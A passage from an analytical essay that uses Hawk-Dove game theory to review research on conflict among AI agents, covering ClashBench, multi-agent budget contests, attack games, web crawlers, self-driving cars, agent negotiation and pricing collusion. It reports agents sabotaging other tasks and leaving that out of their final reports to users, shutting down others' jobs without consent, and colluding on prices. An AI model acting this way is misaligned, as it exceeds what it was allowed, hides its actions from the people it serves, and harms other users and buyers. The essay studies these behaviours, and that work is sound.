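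The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs and deliberately interfered in 68.5% of those. Asking them to avoid affecting existing work lowered the rate of broken tasks only to 38.2%. In 31.9% of the successful takeovers that Xie and colleagues checked, the agent mentioned neither the conflict nor the interference in its final message to the user. Users who see only finished tasks will tend to prefer the more aggressive agent, so these omissions help Hawks spread.

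The existing task was an ordinary program that could not respond to an attack. *ClashBench* therefore measures how agents treat a Dove, and it can't show how often two agents would clash. The high rates fit the finding that models escalate more in Chicken when they expect the other side to swerve.

Agents can also do harm without shutting anything down. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) includes a test in which an agent writing a literature review shares a limited data service with an older program. If the agent uses up the whole allowance, the older program can no longer get data, but this harm would not show up in a count of stopped programs.

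### Agents competing for a shared budget

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied groups of four to 16 agents, each working for a different researcher, that shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four users' jobs needed 288 million tokens, but the budget covered only 100 million. The agents could message one another and stop or shrink one another's jobs.

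GPT and Qwen agents shut down others' jobs without agreement or notice an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode on average, and Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Paliskara and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge whether the owner had agreed, and did not check its judgements against human ones.

The payoffs don't match the Hawk-Dove game, even though this looks like a clear difference between Hawks and Doves. Episodes with such takeovers usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without them, whereas a clash in the Hawk-Dove game destroys value. The score measured the importance of all the work completed, so a takeover could raise it by freeing the budget for more valuable jobs. The score did not measure whether the aggressor's own user gained, which would determine whether the behaviour spread.

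Restraint also lowered scores when nobody set priorities. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible score, compared with 64% when a single Opus 5 agent handled everyone's requests. Many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the proportion that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Idle agents are not necessarily Doves, even though they never attack anyone, because they may simply have failed to compete.

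There was almost no difference between developers in another of the study's settings, where agents arranged group meals and trips. One user in each group had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. At least one agent made a change that went against the request in 72% of episodes with Opus 5, 74% with Sonnet 5, and 65% and 77% with two GPT models.

Some of these agents may not have known about the request. The agent placing the final order had the request in view in only 47% to 67% of episodes, depending on the model. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with the order blocked until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the block. A platform may therefore be able to prevent some apparent aggression by making sure that messages arrive in time.

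### A population with four developers' models

*Worse Together* reports its results separately for each model, as *ClashBench* does. *Emergence World* (2026) has the design closest to a mixed-developer version of Anthropic's experiment. It places ten agents with different roles in a simulated world. In four conditions, all ten agents use the same model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast or Gemini 3 Flash. A fifth condition combines two Claude agents, two GPT agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents.

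The ten roles stay the same in every condition, so researchers can compare how the Claude agent playing the risk researcher, for example, behaves when its neighbours are all Claude and when most are not. A change in its behaviour would suggest that the other developers' agents had affected it, an effect that Anthropic's design can't detect.

Comparisons within the mixed world are less reliable because the agents' roles differ. Gemini, for example, might look peaceful because it plays the conflict mediator. A single mixed population also can't show which mix of models would be stable, since that would take several populations with different proportions of each model. Agents also have a much more direct reason to fight in a contest over one server than in a simulated community.

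### Repeated games of attack or wait

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, from May 2026, agents chose simultaneously in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The outcomes for each agent, from best to worst, were attacking alone, mutual peace, mutual attack, and waiting while the other side attacked. Games lasted up to ten periods, but the agents did not know this in the basic version.

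The experiment tested four models, each playing against copies of itself. Every model played 20 games in the basic version and 20 in each of three variants: with a third agent, with public messages, and with the number of periods announced. The first five rows of the table show the percentage of games that ended in an attack.

| | Basic game | Three agents | Messages | Known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
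| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 30% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| All models | 65% | 81% | 43% | 100% |
| Agents that attacked | 49% | 62% | 26% | 83% |
| Games with two or more attackers | 34% | 64% | 9% | 65% |

Adding a third agent makes an attack more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because one more agent might attack. Based on the results of the basic game, this alone would raise the overall rate from 65% to about 71%. The rest of the increase came mostly from Sonnet, which had never attacked in the basic game. Models' reasoning in three-agent games more often stressed the danger that somebody would strike first.

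Messages roughly halved the share of agents that attacked. Games in which both agents attacked fell from 27 to 7, but games with a single attacker rose slightly, from 25 to 27. Messaging therefore prevented mutual attacks much better than it protected a peaceful agent from an aggressive one.

Reading the messages can't explain most of this effect. Agents could read them only from the second period onwards, yet of the 34 games that ended in an attack, 33 ended in the first period. Knowing that they would be able to talk seems to have made some agents hold back before they had read anything.

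When agents were told that the game would end after the tenth period, an attack occurred in every game. Attacking is the best choice in the tenth period because no periods follow it. An agent that expects an attack in the tenth period has no reason to keep the peace in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. Three-quarters of these games ended in the first period. Sonnet went from no attacks to an attack in every game, so a disposition that seems peaceful in open-ended dealings may do little to prevent attacks when both sides know the dealings will soon end.

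These payoffs make each period a Prisoner's Dilemma, so GPT-5's attacks don't show that it would attack in Hawk-Dove.

No game paired models from different developers, but the first moves can be used to estimate what would happen if they met, since the models knew nothing about their opponents at that point. If the two copies in a game chose independently, GPT-5 attacked about 78% of the time and Gemini about 68%. This assumption fits the basic games well, predicting 26 games with two attackers when there were 27. At these rates, a GPT-5 agent would attack a Sonnet agent in about 78% of games, without retaliation, and a GPT-5 agent and a Gemini agent would both attack in about 53%.

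### When attack and defence are separate choices

In the games so far, an agent's only protection is to attack or to trust its opponent. Bashir, Shamszaman, Song and Han treat defence as a separate decision. In the model of Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, each agent has one of four strategies:

- attack others and defend itself
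- attack without defending itself
- defend itself without attacking
- do neither

Let g be the gain from a successful attack, k the cost of launching one, and d the chance that a defence stops it. Attacking a defended agent earns g(1 − d) − k on average. That is negative when

d > 1 − k/g

If a successful attack adds 1 to the attacker's payoff and every attempt subtracts 0.2, defences must stop more than 80% of attacks to make them unprofitable. If every attempt subtracts 0.5, the threshold falls to 50%.

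Some targets may have no defence, so the average return from attacking also depends on how common defence is. If a share x of agents defend themselves, attacking loses money when x exceeds (1 − k/g)/d. With defences that stop 90% of attacks, this share is 56% when an attempt costs 0.5 and 89% when it costs 0.2. At a cost of 0.05, attacking is profitable even if everyone is defended. Automation that lowers the cost of attacks can therefore make them profitable where they used to lose money, even if defences work as well as before.

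Bashir and colleagues simulated agents that imitate others with higher payoffs. When attacks took few resources and defences were weak, most agents attacked without defending themselves. As attacks took more resources or defences became more effective, agents that both attacked and defended became common, followed by agents that only defended.

The change was gradual when any agent could meet any other. It was much sharper on a grid where each agent dealt with four neighbours, and there agents that only defended took over under a wider range of conditions. Defenders formed clusters that spread and replaced attackers. Population size may partly explain the difference, since the freely mixing simulations had 100 agents and the grid had 10,000, and chance matters more in small populations.

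One result is hard to reconcile with the model's payoffs. When an attack cost 0.8 and could gain only 0.7, the freely mixing population ended up neither attacking nor defending. It makes sense that attacks would disappear, but defence should have remained, because in the basic payoffs an agent that defends itself earns more than an undefended one when nobody attacks.

In the paper's combined payoff table for the four strategies, an agent's own defence makes no difference to its earnings, which contradicts those basic payoffs. This may be a misprint. If the simulations used that table, defence would benefit an agent's neighbours instead of the agent itself, and the clusters would be weaker evidence that self-protection spreads. The threshold for d does not depend on the table.

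In Hawk-Dove, the return on aggression falls as Hawks spread, because they more often fight each other over the same prize. In the cybersecurity model, an attacker takes something its target already has, so two attackers can rob each other, and the return on attacking doesn't fall as attackers spread. Only defence or a higher cost of attacking reduces it. Each agent attacks and defends in turn, and the model averages the two payoffs, but the choices in each role remain different.

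Agents may also stop defending themselves. In Bashir and colleagues' model, only agents that defend themselves benefit from staying safe. If undefended agents also benefited whenever nobody attacked them, defending would only lower an agent's payoff in a peaceful population. Suppose that defending lowers an agent's payoff by 0.4, staying safe raises it by 1, being successfully attacked lowers it by 1, and defences stop 90% of attacks. Defending is then worthwhile only while more than 22% of agents are attackers. Agents would drop their defences when attacks became rare, which would make attacking worthwhile again, so attack and defence would tend to rise and fall in turn.

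The owner of a shared system can break this cycle by defending the agents from one another. In Anthropic's experiment, administrator rights made it easy for any agent to lock out the others. Without those rights, this would have been harder, whatever the agent's disposition.

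## Clashes and exploitation among deployed agents

Experiments in which researchers stage conflicts between agents can't show how often agents clash in ordinary use. Records of deployed software contain few clear clashes, and most of the apparent clashes in the largest count turned out to be routine work. There is better evidence of harm to website owners, people whose agents bargain poorly, and buyers whose sellers have stopped competing.

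### Wikipedia's editing bots

Volunteers have long run programs, known as bots, that edit Wikipedia articles to fix links, remove vandalism and add notices. Different people write these bots, and sometimes one bot reverts another's edit by restoring the earlier version of the page.

In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues counted reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. In the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other humans 3 times. Bots made far more edits, though, and a smaller proportion of their edits were reverts. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years, typically with about a month between reverts. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to cooperate were fighting because their owners did not coordinate.

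In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) examined what the bots were doing when they reverted each other. Two tasks, repairing redirects and updating links between language editions, accounted for 95.8% of the reverts. In February 2009, for example, an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and Xqbot updated a redirect from an old title. Seven months later another editor changed the name back, and DarknessBot, which ran the same code, updated the redirect again. This counted as a revert because it restored the earlier version of the page, although both bots were doing the same job.

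The estimated amount of conflict depends heavily on the definition. Geiger and Halfaker had data on 561,936 reverts between bots in seven language editions.

| What counts as conflict | Share of reverts between bots |
|---|---|
| Every revert | 100% |
| The reverted bot also reverted the other on the same article | 6% |
| Geiger and Halfaker's upper limit for real conflict | 4% |
| Their best estimate | 0.5% |

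The best estimate is that a simple count of reverts overstates conflict by a factor of about 200. Checking whether the other bot reverted back removes most of this error, but some remains because two bots can take turns repairing the same link as people keep renaming a page. Tsvetkova and colleagues found so much reciprocity partly because they followed pairs of bots over time, and two busy bots can revert each other on many different pages without ever disputing the same page.

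The real conflicts came from incompatible instructions or faulty code. Mathbot wrote links in a long form that FrescoBot shortened, and they reverted each other 41 times between 2010 and 2012. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete references that AnomieBOT kept restoring, which led to 396 reverts across 15 pages. None of the four bots could retreat or incur a loss that would make it stop. Both conflicts ended when people noticed them and a developer changed the code.

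CyberBot II automatically labeled its edits as rescuing sources when it was removing them. An agent's account of its work is therefore not enough to identify a clash. Investigators also need to know what the agent's owner asked for, what the agent changed and how the other agent responded.

In a follow-up, *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, Newcomb and Mangane looked more closely at four bots' edits from January 2019. They found malfunctions but no conflict between bots. In many of the reverts, a bot was undoing its own earlier edit to update a list.

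*Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) reports that other bots revert about 2% of bot edits in some language editions of Wikipedia. If 0.5% of those reverts are real conflict, about one bot edit in 10,000 is part of a conflict. The survey adds that the frequency of reverts depends on how often two bots with conflicting instructions happen to reach the same page.

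A rate this low is unlikely to carry over to commercial agents. Wikipedia's bots need approval for each task, and administrators can block them. In the Oxford Internet Institute interview *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*, Tsvetkova's co-author Taha Yasseri pointed out that the bots follow the same rules and are not competing. By contrast, purchasing agents for two households that want the same delivery slot have a reason to fight even when both work perfectly.

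### Crawlers that overload small websites

AI companies use crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, to collect training data. They also use fetchers, which open a page when a user asks a question. Both can overload a small site.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Bot Crushes Seven-Person Company's Website 'Like a DDoS Attack'* quotes a TechCrunch report on Triplegangers, an online shop with more than 65,000 product pages. The site went down while an OpenAI bot was sending it tens of thousands of requests. Girdwood (2026), in *Tabletop news portal EN World fights server slowdowns under 90,000 AI bots*, quotes the owner of a gaming site who blamed slowdowns on waves of AI bots. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) describes 3.6 million requests in one day to a database of American museum donors, nearly all from IP addresses in China. The last two accounts come from the sites'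 owners, and an IP address alone doesn't show which company sent a crawler or why.

For *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, Weinberg (2025) surveyed 43 organisations with online collections, mostly libraries, museums and archives. Traffic had recently risen at 39 of them, and 27 of those blamed bots collecting AI training data. Weinberg warns that organisations with such problems were more likely to respond.

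These cases are overuse of a shared resource, and none is a Hawk-Dove contest between crawlers. Two crawlers can copy the same page, so neither has to yield for the other to succeed. Together they use up the server's capacity, and most of the harm falls on the site's owner and human readers. That harm does little to discourage the agents that cause it, as in the large-group simulations, where everyone shared the damage.

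Crawlers can overload a site even when each one stays within its rate limit. In *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip*, Hoetzlein (2025) studied the website of the Community Science Institute, which tests water quality in New York State. Hoetzlein estimated that crawlers made up 80% to 95% of the site's traffic. They slowed the site for people, although most requests were within normal rate limits. If a server can deliver 1,000 pages a minute and each crawler is allowed 40, then 26 crawlers running at their limit will overload it.

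Crawler operators can cause such problems without meaning to. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes crawling from the computing centre where researchers trained the Apertus language model. The traffic set off alarms at internet providers because it looked like an attempt to knock sites offline. Some of the traffic came from checking whether websites had opted out of crawling.

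Crawlers can also burden a site more than their number of requests suggests. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, report that bots account for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that takes the most resources to serve. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia stores in data centres near its readers. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from a central data centre.

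### Whether fetchers back off

When a site refuses a request or starts to fail, a fetcher can press on or yield. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured this choice by asking AI services about pages on servers that the researchers controlled. The first row of the table gives the median number of requests per question, and the next three show how the fetchers responded to deliberate faults.

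| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Requests after a temporary server error | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Requests after "forbidden" or "not found" | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |
| Redirects followed in an endless loop | 1 | 9 | 57–77 |
| Checks the site's rules for bots | No | Yes | No |

Anthropic's fetcher usually stopped after one failure, OpenAI's kept retrying after server errors, and xAI's sent several requests at once whether or not there had been an error. When the server's response specified a ten-second wait, none of the fetchers waited and then retried. OpenAI's retries would make an overload worse, because a failing server would receive at least three requests for each question instead of one.

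Developers set these defaults, and they were measured on live services, so they are unusually direct evidence of disposition. They show how the fetchers treat a website, but not how they would treat a rival agent. Defaults can also differ between one company's products. Anthropic's fetcher is the most restrained of the three, but PatronView's owner calculated that Anthropic's crawler read 35,000 pages for every visitor that Claude sent to the site.

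Websites' defences can penalise the developers whose fetchers yield. A site that bans AI fetchers in robots.txt, the file that lists its rules for bots, stops only Anthropic's, since OpenAI's and xAI's don't check the file. A site that blocks fetchers by name also stops OpenAI's, but not xAI's, whose requests carry the label of an ordinary web browser. Users who compare the services may conclude that the one that follows the rules most closely is the worst at reading the web, which would favour fetchers that ignore the rules.

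Many sites now block AI crawlers as a group. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Over the following months, nearly seven times as many sites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers. PatronView's owner went further and blocked all visitors from China, Vietnam and Singapore. Such measures make crawling harder, but a crawler's operator gains nothing from restraining it if sites block it anyway.

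### Self-driving cars as predictable Doves

A self-driving car that always stops for a person in its path gives pedestrians little reason to wait. In the 2018 article *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to analyse street crossings and concluded that pedestrians could step out in front of such cars with impunity. He also predicted that this would slow the cars in cities and might discourage people from using them.

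Whether pedestrians can recognise a self-driving car affects whether they step out in front of it. Suppose being hit is 10,000 times as bad for a pedestrian as waiting for a car to pass. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if fewer than about one car in 10,000 would fail to stop. If one human driver in 1,000 is too distracted to stop, compared with one self-driving car in a million, pedestrians who can tell them apart will wait for human drivers and step out in front of self-driving cars. If pedestrians can't tell them apart, stepping out isn't worthwhile until self-driving cars make up about 90% of traffic. Until then, the danger from human drivers deters pedestrians from stepping out in front of self-driving cars too, much as Retaliators protect Doves.

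In 2016, Volvo engineer Erik Coelingh told the Observer that the company would leave its self-driving test cars in London unmarked, because other drivers might otherwise challenge them by braking hard or getting in their way. In focus groups that the London School of Economics ran with the tyre maker Goodyear that year, some drivers expected to push in front of self-driving cars because the cars would stop. These are predictions and intentions, so they are weaker evidence than observed behaviour.

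People in San Francisco have since taken advantage of the cars' caution. In 2023, activists immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. In 2024, men stood in front of a taxi operated by Waymo, Google's sister company, and asked its passenger for her phone number while the car waited. These cases show that people can exploit a machine that won't drive at them, but not how often pedestrians or drivers take the right of way from self-driving cars in ordinary traffic.

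Developers have started to make their cars less yielding. Waymo changed the default driving behavior of its fleet, and in 2025 the company's David Margines told the Wall Street Journal that it wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". That October, Tesla introduced an optional driver-assistance setting called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the other settings.

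A company can make such a change to its whole fleet with a software update, without waiting for customers to abandon cars that yield too much. But assertiveness works only when the other side has something to fear. A car can claim its turn at a junction or merge into a small gap because other drivers also want to avoid a collision. It can't credibly threaten a pedestrian who knows it will always brake.

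### Weaker agents in a market for real goods

People may not notice when their shopping agent pays too much. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test of this with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then traded without consulting them. In the version of the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

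Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, including the one whose results counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, then its smallest. Participants didn't know about the difference in models until they had completed a survey.

In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. Comparing sales of the same items across all four markets, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The table combines these estimates.

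| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Price compared with a deal between two Haiku agents |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Opus | $2.45 lower |
| Opus | Opus | $0.23 higher |
| Opus | Haiku | $2.68 higher |

The price gap between a seller's best and worst match is $5.13, about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. When both sides had Opus, their advantages almost cancelled out. So if everyone upgraded to Opus, prices would hardly change, although people might complete more deals.

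These results show a difference in capability, not that Opus is a Hawk or Haiku a Dove. A weak negotiator may concede because it misjudges what an item is worth. When selling a lab-grown ruby, for example, Haiku asked for $40 and accepted $35, while Opus asked for $60 and got $65 after several buyers bid against each other. Opus did better by asking for more and attracting competing offers, and there is no sign that it threatened anyone.

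Some employees asked their agents to bargain hard and others asked them to be friendly, so the experiment also tested the effect of disposition. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of selling an item or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices before trading began. Telling a weak agent to be tougher may therefore do little to protect its user. The experiment had only 69 participants, all colleagues at one company, and could easily have missed a modest effect.

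### Whether users notice

The survey suggests that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily have arisen by chance.

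Selection through users depends on what they can see. With selection by imitation, all 28 would have moved towards Opus if they had recognised the better results. Instead, 17 would have moved towards Opus and 11 towards Haiku, a net movement about a fifth as strong. Even that may be optimistic for a real market, because these participants could compare all four versions' results side by side, while a shopper normally sees only the price their own agent paid.

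The people with the stronger agent didn't notice their advantage either, and this lack of awareness also slows the spread of exploiters. But a shop that sells thousands of items can measure which agent earns more, while a household makes too few purchases to tell. Selection may therefore act on sellers' agents but hardly affect buyers' agents.

Suppose again that V = 4 and C = 10, and that a fixed 30% of buyers' agents are Hawks. A seller's agent averages 1.9 if it escalates and 1.4 if it yields, so sellers that learn from their results will all come to escalate. Clashes then occur in 30% of encounters. Buyers whose agents yield get nothing, and buyers whose agents escalate lose 3 on average. If buyers could see these losses, they would switch to agents that yield, and the clashes would stop. But the sellers would still take the whole prize, so comparing past results would not be enough to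 get buyers a better deal.

An independent service could distinguish poor agents from unlucky purchases by having different agents buy the same items and publishing the prices they paid. This would work less well if sellers recognised the test purchases and offered better prices on them.

### When sellers stop competing

Buyers can end up worse off when sellers avoid conflict with each other. Anthropic also placed three to eight AI agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they could communicate privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

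When sellers avoid undercutting each other, their customers pay more. Suppose two shops buy a product for 10 per unit and sell it to 100 customers, each of whom wants one unit and will pay up to 16. If both shops charge 16, they split the customers evenly and earn 300 each. If one cuts its price to 15, it gets all the customers and earns 500, while the other earns nothing. If they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 10, neither makes a profit, but the customers pay 600 less in total than they would at 16.

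In this market, a shop plays Dove by charging 16 and Hawk by undercutting. The payoffs lie on the border between Hawk-Dove and the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a shop earns nothing whether it joins a price war or keeps its price at 16 while the other undercuts it. If the shops sold below cost in a price war, the game would be Hawk-Dove.

Price matching works as a form of retaliation. If a shop cuts its price to 15 and its rival immediately does the same, each earns 250 instead of 300. Retaliation can therefore keep prices high by deterring price cuts, even though it also protects peaceful agents from exploiters.

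Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that pricing software can have this effect outside the laboratory. In a 2020 working paper, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied stations after the software became widely available in 2017. They could not directly observe which stations used it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

Fuel stations that adopted the pricing software raised their profit margins only if they had local competitors. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if one adopted it but rose by 28% if both did. If the software had simply been better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without local competitors should also have benefited. The pattern fits weaker competition better, although it doesn't prove that the programs colluded.

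Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted the software, which suggests the programs needed time to learn that price cuts were unprofitable. The agents in Anthropic's experiment agreed on minimum prices within three rounds when they could talk. They may have found it easier because they behaved alike, and Anthropic warns that similar agents can stop competing with one another. Agents from several developers might take longer to settle on high prices, but public price lists would still let them match each other's prices.
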